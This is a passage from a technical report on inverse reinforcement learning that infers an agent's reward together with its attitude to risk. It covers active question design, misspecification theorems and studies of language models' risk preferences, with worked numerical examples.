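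A risk-neutral agent that gives each door an even chance would also turn down the 4, but it would be just as happy to open the left door every time. For a finite problem, the minimax theorem guarantees that some fixed belief over the convex hull makes the robust agent's policy optimal. A risk-neutral agent with a fixed belief therefore remains a possible explanation, but its belief may make many policies equally good and so not explain why it chose the one that the learner observed.

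An agent that plans for whole environments can also make choices that depend on events that didn't happen. Suppose a ball is either red or black, and the agent has no idea which. The agent tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent can either take a sure 4 or bet on red, which returns 10 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent has no choice, and gets 10 if the ball is black. The table gives the expected return of each plan before the toss.

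| Plan for heads | Ball is red | Ball is black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The agent plans to bet because the bet pays if the colour is red and the payment after tails comes if it is black, so each covers the case in which the other pays nothing. Without the payment after tails, the bet would return 5 or 0 and the sure amount would return 2 whatever the colour, so the agent would take the sure 4. If the agent keeps to its plan, what it does after heads depends on what it would have received after tails. A learner that looked only at choices after heads would see the agent bet on an unknown colour and wrongly conclude that it doesn't mind unknown odds.

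## Choosing the situations in which to watch the agent

Each environment in which a learner watches an agent has its own feasible set. If the agent has the same reward and attitude everywhere, the true combination belongs to all of these sets, so the learner can discard any combination outside their intersection. Adding an environment either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged. For example, watching a driver keep the same gap on a second, identical road rules out nothing more. A learner that can choose the environments can avoid such repetition.

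### Designed tasks for a risk-neutral agent

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied the most favourable case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is risk-neutral, its reward depends only on the state, and the learner can set every transition probability. The search has two stages:

1. The learner pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two states in each pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.
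2. In every other state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble between the best and worst states. The learner adjusts the odds for each state, halving the range of its possible rewards each time.

With 100 states, it takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 more to find the worst, and another 7 to determine all the other rewards to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

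The second stage relies on the agent being risk-neutral. Suppose the best state is worth 10, the worst 0 and a third state 4. A CVaR agent with λ = 5/6 is indifferent between the third state and an even chance of the best or the worst, so the search would assign the third state a value of 5. A risk-neutral agent with that reward would give the same answers, so the mistake can't be detected from them. It could be detected by offering choices between guaranteed outcomes. Ignoring discounting, the CVaR agent prefers one visit each to the best and worst states, worth 10 in total, to two visits to the third, worth 8. If the third state were worth 5, the agent would be indifferent.

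Learners rarely have complete control, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that eliminates the largest volume of the feasible set in the worst case. They prove that it needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. In their tests, the learner could move only the walls of a maze, but it could still compare the values of goals by changing how far the agent had to travel to each. With their discount factor of 0.8, an agent that prefers a goal 4 steps away to one 11 steps away must value the nearer goal at more than 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the farther one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to tasks that the learner doesn't choose.

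### When two environments are enough

For a softmax agent, a single environment leaves the learner one number short for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment, or a second discount factor in the same environment, can supply the missing numbers. The same reward has to explain both policies, so for every state and action

τ log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)*V*(*s′*) = τ log π̃(*a* | *s*) + *Ṽ*(*s*) − γ̃ Σ *p̃*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)*Ṽ*(*s′*),

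where the tildes mark the second environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If they differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for two environments to be enough.

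A unique reward can still be wrong if the learner assumes the wrong planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats the discount factors as unknown. In a toy problem with two agents, exactly one reward reproduced both policies for each assumed pair of discount factors, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With the full set of agents, only the true discount factors fitted the policies. A wrong assumption about risk could go unnoticed in the same way until the learner has seen enough environments.

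Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so the choice of the next environment matters. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they would reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial pass did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally good.

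This method also assumes risk neutrality. Its guarantee covers an agent that falls short of the best average return, but with an added error proportional to the shortfall. Choosing better mazes wouldn't remove this error for a cautious agent.

### What it takes to identify a utility

Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for a utility function of the total return, which usually can't be determined from behaviour in one environment. With at least three states, two actions and two steps, the learner can identify the utility uniquely if it knows every deterministic optimal policy for every possible choice of transition probabilities and rewards.

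No learner could meet this condition, because it would have to know the agent's reward in each of infinitely many environments. It would also have to know which actions tie, although an agent that finds two actions equally good may only ever take one. Ties are valuable because they give equations, whereas a single choice gives only an inequality. For example, if *U*(0) = 0, *U*(10) = 10, and the agent is indifferent between a sure 4 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability *w* and 0 otherwise, then *U*(4) = 10*w*.

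An approximate answer requires much less. A learner that can offer such gambles directly can find *U*(4) to within 1% of the full range in 7 choices by adjusting *w* after each choice. Doing the same for every whole number from 1 to 9 takes 63 choices. Since *U* is increasing, *U*(4.5) lies between *U*(4) and *U*(5).

These are the same offers as in Amin and Singh's second stage. A learner that assumes risk neutrality interprets the switching points as rewards, while one that is given the rewards interprets them as utilities. To infer both the reward and the attitude to risk, the learner needs questions whose answers depend on the two in different ways.

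### Separating any two candidates

Cheng and colleagues show that such questions exist. They describe an agent by a cost for each state, a mixture of CVaRs and, when there are many steps, a discount factor. For any two different combinations on the learner's list, they prove that some environment has no policy that is optimal for both. Their main assumptions are:

- The list is finite and includes the true combination.
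- The learner can set all the transition probabilities, and the agent always chooses optimally.
- There are at least three states and two actions. Each state has a different cost, and the costs run from 0 to 1.
- The agent gives only limited weight to the very worst outcomes, which excludes an agent that considers nothing else.

Three cost levels are necessary because, with two, every agent picks the action with the lower chance of the higher cost, whatever its attitude to uncertainty. The list contains only agents that prefer lower costs, which excludes the negated pair that no environment could rule out.

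For example, let the costs be 0, *c* and 1. One candidate has *c* = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, and the other has *c* = 0.4 and is risk-neutral (λ = 1).

| Choice | *c* = 0.5, λ = 0.8 | *c* = 0.4, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain cost of *c*, or a cost of 1 with probability *q* | Gambles if *q* < 0.4 | Gambles if *q* < 0.4 |
| A cost of *c* with probability 0.8, or a cost of 1 with probability 0.36 | 0.50 against 0.45, takes the second | 0.32 against 0.36, takes the first |

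The first type of choice never separates the candidates, because it reveals only the product *c*λ. The second choice separates them at once.

After each choice, the learner computes its regret under every candidate, which is how much riskier the choice was than the best available one by that candidate's standards. It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to

e^(−*k* × total regret).

The true candidate always has zero regret. If the agent takes the 0.36 chance of a cost of 1, the risk-neutral candidate's regret is 0.04. With *k* = 4, its weight relative to the other candidate falls by 15%. A strict learner would eliminate the risk-neutral candidate immediately, but gradual weighting could make the method more tolerant of the agent's occasional mistakes. A larger *k* makes the method settle on a candidate faster, but also makes it more likely to settle on the wrong one.

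To choose the next environment, the learner takes the two candidates with the highest weights and computes each one's regret for acting as the other would. It looks for the environment where the product of these regrets is largest. In the second row of the table, the product is 0.05 × 0.04. Another version averages this product over pairs of candidates drawn according to their weights.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on a list of 36 candidates, with 500 environments to choose from. Both rules identified the agent much faster than choosing questions at random, which took up to 5,000 rounds. Learning took longer when the discount factor was also unknown. Cheng and colleagues also prove that one question can be enough when the learner knows the costs, if the question offers each candidate an option that only that candidate would choose.

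In another test, the agent's true CVaR level was 0.24, which was not on the learner's list of candidates. The list ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.04, so the true level fell halfway between two candidates. Designed questions eventually made the learner nearly certain of one candidate, while random questions never did. Cheng and colleagues count this in favour of the designed questions, but the learner's confidence was misplaced because every candidate was wrong, and a high weight shows only that a candidate did better than the others on the list.

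*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for mistaken answers but assumes the costs are known. Each question usually concerns the two most likely candidates, but sometimes a random pair, so that an early run of mistakes can't permanently exclude the true candidate. The weight on wrong candidates eventually falls exponentially, but the proven bound is very loose. With five candidates, random pairs in 10% of rounds, answers that are right at least 90% of the time and a 5% failure rate, the bound guarantees nothing until after more than four million questions, although the simulations needed only about 100.

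### Designing a question by hand

Suppose a CVaR agent takes a sure 4 over a coin toss for 10 or nothing, but prefers the toss to a sure 3. The toss is worth 10 − 5/λ to the agent, so a learner that knows the rewards can infer that λ is between 0.714 and 0.833. If all values in this range are equally likely, the best sure amount to offer next is the one that divides the range in half, at λ = 0.774. That amount is 10 − 5/0.774 ≈ 3.54.

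If the agent takes the 3.54, λ is below 0.774 and the next offer should be 3.28. If it tosses the coin, the next offer should be 3.78. Four questions in all narrow the range of possible values for λ to a width of less than 0.01.

Changing the odds can make the answers more reliable. If the chance of winning is *w*, the gamble is worth 10[1 − (1 − *w*)/λ], or nothing when λ is below 1 − *w*. If the agent makes mistakes, this worth should change as quickly as possible with λ, so 1 − *w* should be as large as the range of λ allows, which is 0.714. The agent then chooses between a sure 0.77 and a 29% chance of 10. This choice divides the range of λ at the same point as the offer of 3.54, but a given difference in λ changes the gamble's worth by 43% more.

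The coin can't distinguish among very cautious agents (λ below 0.5), because it is worth nothing to any of them and they all take any sure amount instead. To divide this range, the learner could offer a choice between a sure 6 and a 90% chance of 10, which separates agents with λ below 0.25 from those above it.

### Choosing what the car in front does

Chen and colleagues modify the method that cuts down an estimate of the risk envelope. Their learner chooses disturbances while the agent acts, so that fewer cuts repeat earlier ones. The direction of a cut depends only on the observed action's cost under each disturbance, so the learner can predict it without knowing the envelope. For each possible next disturbance, the learner simulates many responses and measures how much the resulting cuts would differ in direction from earlier useful ones. It then picks a disturbance at random, giving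 higher probability to those whose simulated cuts differ more. In one example with three disturbances, the probabilities were 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. The learner drew the first, and the cut from the agent's response removed a region that a run of the original method still hadn't explored after 47 steps.

In simulations, the active version converged faster than the original method and varied less between runs, mainly because it avoided the original's slowest runs.

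The evidence from people is much weaker. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that, every four seconds, either kept its speed, accelerated or braked. Chen and colleagues picked these manoeuvres at random with fixed probabilities and only afterwards checked what their rule would have chosen. At the moment that revealed most about one risk-seeking driver, the rule gave a 42% chance to accelerating, 38% to keeping speed and 20% to braking. This mild preference doesn't show that using the rule would have made learning from this driver faster.

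### Agents that learn or answer strategically

Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on the same drivers because people tend to change their driving style between sessions to do better. Active sampling could make this worse. If the lead car brakes more often because braking is informative, the driver may come to expect more braking, which would change the envelope while the learner is measuring it.

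Payment can also affect the answers. If the experimenter pays for every choice, an agent with a utility of its total return gets richer as the questions continue. Paying for only one randomly chosen question avoids this but can distort the answers of other agents. Suppose a CVaR agent with λ = 0.8 applies CVaR to its total payment and faces two questions, one of which pays nothing whatever it answers. A coin toss for 10 is worth 3.75 to the agent if that is the only question, but when one of the two questions is drawn at random for payment, the agent prefers any sure amount above 1.67 to the toss.

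An agent that knows how the learner chooses questions can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose the agent receives whatever it chooses each time, and the coin toss is worth 3.5 to it. If it answers honestly, it takes the 3.54, then turns down the 3.28 and tosses the coin, for a total of 7.04. If it pretends to be bolder and tosses the coin first, its next offer is 3.78, and the total rises to 7.28. The learner can prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance or asking a single question with many options, but then it can't adapt to the answers.

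Some informative situations are too dangerous to create. A learner can't raise the chance of a real collision to see how a driver responds, and Cheng and colleagues note that it can't make cars disobey the laws of physics either. It can use a simulator, but a driver may be less cautious when nobody can get hurt. It can also restrict itself to safe situations and extrapolate. For risk-neutral agents, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a new situation depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error. The same problem arises with an agent's attitude to rare disasters if the learner has only seen the agent face small, frequent losses.

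### Asking language models

Researchers can ask language models thousands of questions without danger, and a model that starts each conversation afresh can't learn from earlier ones. Recent studies mostly use hypothetical gambles.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gambles with prizes of $100, $50 and nothing. In one task, the model starts with $100 and states the most it would pay for a gamble. In another, it chooses between two gambles. With only two prize levels, a CVaR agent's choices between gambles would reveal nothing about its attitude to risk.

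*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) fits a power utility to models' predictions of how people would choose between lotteries, and compares it with the people's own answers. For participants in Nanjing and Hong Kong, the predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. The comparison measures how well a model predicts people's caution, not how cautious the model itself is.

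*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested 54 models from six companies with surveys, lotteries and dilemmas. It asked most questions ten times, and it reversed the order of the options in half of the lottery trials so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like caution.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures how often a model prefers a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds. Most models almost always chose the known odds, far more consistently than people do. When researchers steered the models towards sadness, two of the smaller ones moved closer to indifference. Without bets on the opposite colour, this preference could also reflect a pessimistic belief about the urn with unknown odds. A model may also recognise Ellsberg's problem from its training data and repeat the usual answer.

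These gamble tasks don't separate attitude to risk from reward. They treat the stated dollars as the reward, but the model never receives any money, and there is no evidence that larger amounts are more rewarding to it. Even if they are, one-off choices reveal only the combined function *U*(*r*(*x*)), so a risk-averse model can give the same answers as a risk-neutral model for which the second $50 adds less reward than the first. A better test would be a multi-round game in which the model's actions have consequences within the game. Researchers could first use choices between guaranteed outcomes to establish which outcomes the model prefers, then offer the same gambles after it has won different amounts.

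## Checking whether the assumed attitude is right

A learner that assumes the wrong attitude can predict an agent's choices perfectly in the situation it learned from. Suppose a CVaR agent with λ = 0.8 values a prize at 10 and chooses repeatedly between a sure 4 and a coin toss for the prize. The toss is worth 3.75 to the agent, so with softmax choice and τ = 1 the agent chooses the toss 44% of the time. A learner that assumes risk neutrality, and doesn't know what the prize is worth, infers a value of 7.5, which also makes the toss worth 3.75. More data of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in this wrong value.

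The mistake shows when the odds change. The table gives the share of occasions on which the agent goes for the prize.

| Choice | Agent | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 4, or a 50% chance of the prize | 44% | 44% |
| A sure 7.75, or a 90% chance of the prize | 73% | 27% |
| A sure 8.75, or the prize itself | 78% | 22% |

The prediction gets worse as the prize becomes more certain, which random error wouldn't explain. A good fit to the first row supports only the combination of reward and attitude, not the way the learner divided the behaviour between them, because a different division fits equally well.

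### When a wrong model still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far an agent can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Let *f* be the planner the learner assumes and *g* the agent's actual planner. If the agent's reward is *R*, the learner sees the policy *g*(*R*) and returns some reward *R′* with *f*(*R′*) = *g*(*R*). In the example, the prize is worth 10 under *R* and 7.5 under *R′*.

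The assumed planner *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* if *R′* is always equivalent to *R*. The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can, and that *f* leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies by expected return in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove the following when any reward is possible:

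- A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice tolerates no misspecification at all.
- A learner that assumes risk-neutral softmax choice gets the best policies right if and only if the agent takes every action sometimes and takes the actions with the highest expected return most often. It gets the whole ranking right only if its one mistake is the temperature.
- A learner that assumes a bonus for unpredictability gets the whole ranking right only if its one mistake is the size of the bonus.
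- None of these learners tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so equivalence can't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. An assumed planner is ε-robust if the distance between *R* and *R′* never exceeds ε and conditions like those above hold.

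In a problem with a single state, we can calculate the distance between two rewards by listing each action's expected reward under each of them, subtracting each list's average, scaling each list to Euclidean length 1 and halving the distance between the lists. If the sure 4 and the coin toss are the only options, their true expected rewards are 4 and 5, but the learner infers 4 and 3.75. This reverses their order, so the distance is 1. If the agent can also choose to get nothing, the distance falls to 0.12. The loss from following the inferred reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Taking the 4 instead of the toss loses the whole gap when those are the only options, but a fifth of it when the agent can also choose to get nothing.

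A wrong discount factor can cause large errors even if it is nearly right. Suppose an agent can travel directly to its destination for a reward of 5, or go through a stop on the way. Two rewards for the longer route are possible:

- The agent gets 4 at the stop and nothing afterwards.
- The agent gets 904 at the stop and loses 1,000 on the last leg.

If the agent's discount factor is 0.90, the longer route is worth 4 in both cases, because 904 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 4. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and the learner must return the same answer. But if the learner assumes 0.89, the longer route is worth 14 in the second case, so the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. The distance between the rewards is 1, so any single answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for any two different discount factors, in every environment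 where actions affect what happens next.

This is a worst-case result, and the huge rewards that cancel each other out are contrived. If no single reward could exceed 10, the longer route in this example would be worth at most about 4.07 at a discount factor of 0.89, and the ranking would stay the same. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may remove such cases, but the learner must then be sure the true reward satisfies the restriction.

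### What the theorems imply for cautious agents

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves risk aversion and prospect theory to future work because none of the three standard models includes them. Some of its theorems still apply to cautious agents.

The softmax result applies to any agent the learner might observe. If an agent usually takes the sure 4 over a toss worth 5 on average, its most frequent choice isn't the action with the highest expected return. A learner that assumes risk-neutral softmax choice is therefore not robust to this agent.

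The theorem about discount factors requires only that potential shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour. This is true of agents that apply CVaR step by step and of robust agents with rectangular uncertainty sets. So a learner could know such an agent's attitude to uncertainty exactly and still infer a badly wrong reward because it assumed a slightly wrong discount factor.

The theorem about transition probabilities doesn't carry over in the same way. It relies on moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average, which doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a move to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 3 for landing straight right and 0 for each diagonal, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal.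 Moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed. Both rewards average 1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left, so a risk-neutral agent behaves the same under both. On a grid that isn't slippery, where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

A cautious agent that judges each move by the worst third of outcomes is indifferent between right and up under the first reward, but prefers right under the second. A learner that knows this attitude can therefore use the agent's choices to infer its reward.

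On the slippery grid, the two rewards are at distance 0 because the distance compares policies by expected return. A cautious car could still drive differently under each reward, so an engineer who gives the inferred reward to such a car can't rely on a distance of 0 to guarantee that it will drive as intended.

In other cases the distance exaggerates the harm. An agent with λ = 0.99 values the coin toss at about 4.95 and prefers a sure 4.97. A risk-neutral learner that sees only this choice reverses the true ranking. The distance is then 1, although following the wrong ranking lowers the expected reward by only 0.03.

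### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about how error in the assumed model of the agent affects the inferred reward. They measure error in the model by the relative entropy between the agent's action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

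The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recordings and any assumed model, an agent can be arbitrarily close to the model and still have its reward inferred with more than half the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues construct this agent by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings, and they consider such an agent unlikely in practice.

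The encouraging theorem assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least *c*. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/*c* times the model's average error over the states the agent visits.

In the coin toss, the prize is worth 10 and the learner considers any value from 6 to 12. If the agent's λ is 0.98, the model's error is about 0.001, and the theorem limits the squared error in the prize to 0.08. The actual squared error is 0.04, because the learner infers a value of 9.8. If λ is 0.8, the model's error is 0.19 and the limit is about 21, which is more than the largest possible squared error. The limit is therefore useful for agents that are nearly risk-neutral but of little use for clearly cautious ones.

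Hong and colleagues also ran tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with human players. Small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be large when two rewards rank policies identically, and small when they rank them in opposite orders. They add that the theorems assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. They also show that continuous models of behaviour, including softmax models of cautious agents, are never robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. For example, with τ = 1, an agent that values two options at 0.01 and −0.01 picks the first 50.5% of the time. Swapping the values lowers this to 49.5%, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because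 adding a large shaping term can make a reward big enough without affecting behaviour.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues describe what usually happens when a few parameters determine the reward and the data are enough to identify them, while Skalse and Abate describe what can happen when any reward is possible. Inferring an attitude from near-ties is risky in both settings.

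### Simulated agents with known biases

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested wrong models on simulated agents. They started from the standard planning equation and changed one part at a time. Two of the changes resemble the attitudes in this report:

- A pessimistic planner tilts the probabilities towards bad outcomes as the penalised model does, but doesn't add the penalty back. It therefore values a gamble lower than the penalised model would at the same θ.
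- A loss-averse planner replaces a gain of *r* by log(1 + *r*) and a loss of *r* by −*c* log(1 + *r*).

Other planners were impatient, looked only a few steps ahead or overestimated their control over events. The main test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each, and 64 possible rewards. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities exactly, so any failure came from the model rather than the computation. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the log probability it gave the true reward.

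A learner that assumed softmax choice for a biased agent could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming softmax. This suggests that choosing the right family of attitudes may matter more than knowing the exact λ or θ, though the tests didn't include CVaR agents or robust agents with uncertainty sets.

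Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a reward than rational behaviour, provided that the learner knows the bias. In the random MDPs, this was true for every type of bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias, and strong optimism helped most. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all of them, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386. It gained 0.696 from a driver who planned three steps ahead. Likewise, the cautious agent on the slippery grid is informative because its choices vary with differences in the reward that a risk-neutral agent ignores.

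Such tests cannot distinguish the loss-averse planner from a risk-neutral agent with different rewards. The planner transforms each reward before planning, so the two behave identically. The learner can recover the original rewards only because the researchers tell it the transformation.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, learned the agent's bias instead of guessing it, by training a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. The network takes a map and a reward, repeatedly applies an operation that resembles the planning equation, and outputs action probabilities. The researchers adjusted the network until it reproduced the agent's policies. They then kept it fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's output matched the agent's behaviour.

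The no-free-lunch theorem means that this can't work without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They add one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks and can train the planner on those first.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal, so the learner can train the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner near the optimal one.

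They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around a grid. One underconfident agent underestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, so it took long detours around penalties. Like agent C with the balls, this agent is cautious because of a mistaken belief, so the tests don't show whether a network could learn an aversion to known risks or to ambiguity.

The results were mixed. A learned planner could give more accurate reward estimates than a wrong assumption about the bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between pure learning and fixed assumptions. A family of risk attitudes with a few free parameters is one example.

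### Caution recorded as a taste

In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) studied people who inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump added 10 points, and the participant could cash out at any time, but a burst lost all the points from that balloon. The bursting point was equally likely to be any number of pumps from 1 to 128, so stopping at 64 gives the highest average score. The participants were 23 students in Beijing who didn't know the odds. They averaged 29 pumps and cashed out before a burst on 74% of the balloons.

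The average of 29 pumps makes participants look more cautious than they were, because bursts cut some attempts short. A participant who plans to stop at *k* pumps has a *k*/128 chance of a burst. 26% of the balloons burst, which implies an average planned stop of about 33 pumps.

Liu and colleagues explained the behaviour with a reward that had 11 weighted features. Most of these recorded what had happened at the same pump number on earlier balloons, and one counted the pumps so far. They then split the participants into a bold half and a cautious half. A burst on the previous balloon had more weight in the cautious half's reward, while the number of pumps so far had more weight in the bold half's.

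This approach describes the choices but doesn't explain them. The features include neither the points at stake nor the chance of a burst, so the fitted reward can't predict how people would react if either changed. The weight on the previous burst may also show that cautious participants were still learning the odds, in which case the model represents a changing belief as a preference.

At least five agents would plan to stop at 33. The table gives their parameters, which we can work out from the fact that a plan to stop at *k* earns 10*k* points with probability 1 − *k*/128. The table assumes that the first, second and last agents already know the true odds. The next three columns show where each agent would plan to stop after one change, and the last column shows whether the agent would pay 60 points for a bet that returns 100 if the next balloon's bursting point is 66 or lower.

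| Agent | Learns the true odds | Each pump pays 100 | Has 1,000 points already | Takes the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility of total points, *a* = 0.35 | 33 | 33 | 59 | No |
| CVaR for each balloon, λ = 0.52 | 33 | 33 | 33 | No |
| Risk-neutral, believes the limit is 66 pumps | 64 | 33 | 33 | Yes |
| Worst case over limits from 66 to 128 | 64 | 33 | 33 | No |
| Risk-neutral, dislikes a burst by 620 points | 33 | 61 | 33 | No |

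Each of the five agents has a different row, so the four tests together can identify which agent a participant resembles, which no number of additional balloons of the original kind could do.

### A procedure for checking

The balloon task suggests a general procedure for testing an assumed attitude:

1. Observe choices without uncertainty to learn about the reward. For example, let participants burst a balloon after their points are safe, and see whether they would give up points to avoid it.
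2. Fit several rival models with the same kind of noise. Include a risk-neutral model whose probabilities can differ from the true ones, which the driving studies left out.
3. Simulate an agent from each fitted model and run the whole analysis on it. If the analysis mistakes a simulated CVaR agent for one with a wrong belief, it can't separate the two in real data either.
4. Find situations where the fitted models disagree, and write down their predictions before collecting the data. Vary the stakes, what the agent knows about the odds and how much it has already earned. Pay out the earlier earnings at random, so that they carry no information about the odds.
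5. Repeat some choices to measure how consistent the agent is. If every model predicts new choices much less well than this consistency allows, all of them are probably wrong.
6. Report every combination of reward and attitude that fits, along with what each one predicts for the intended use.

The fourth step can save a lot of data. In the opening example, the cautious model predicts that the agent will go for the 90% chance 73% of the time, and the risk-neutral model predicts 27%. If one of them is right, about seven such choices are enough on average to favour it by 20 to 1. In the original coin toss, both models predict 44%, so no number of choices would distinguish them.

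The last step matters because, as Lazzati and Metelli proved, utilities that fit the same behaviour can predict different choices elsewhere. Suppose we estimate from the balloon data that a participant planned to stop between 30 and 36 pumps. A power utility then fits with *a* between 0.31 and 0.39, and CVaR fits with λ between 0.47 and 0.56. If nobody has tested the effect of earlier earnings, the result should include both ranges. For a participant who already has 1,000 points, the power utility predicts a stop at around 59 pumps and CVaR predicts one at around 33, so the learner needs a test of the effect of earlier earnings before it can advise that participant.
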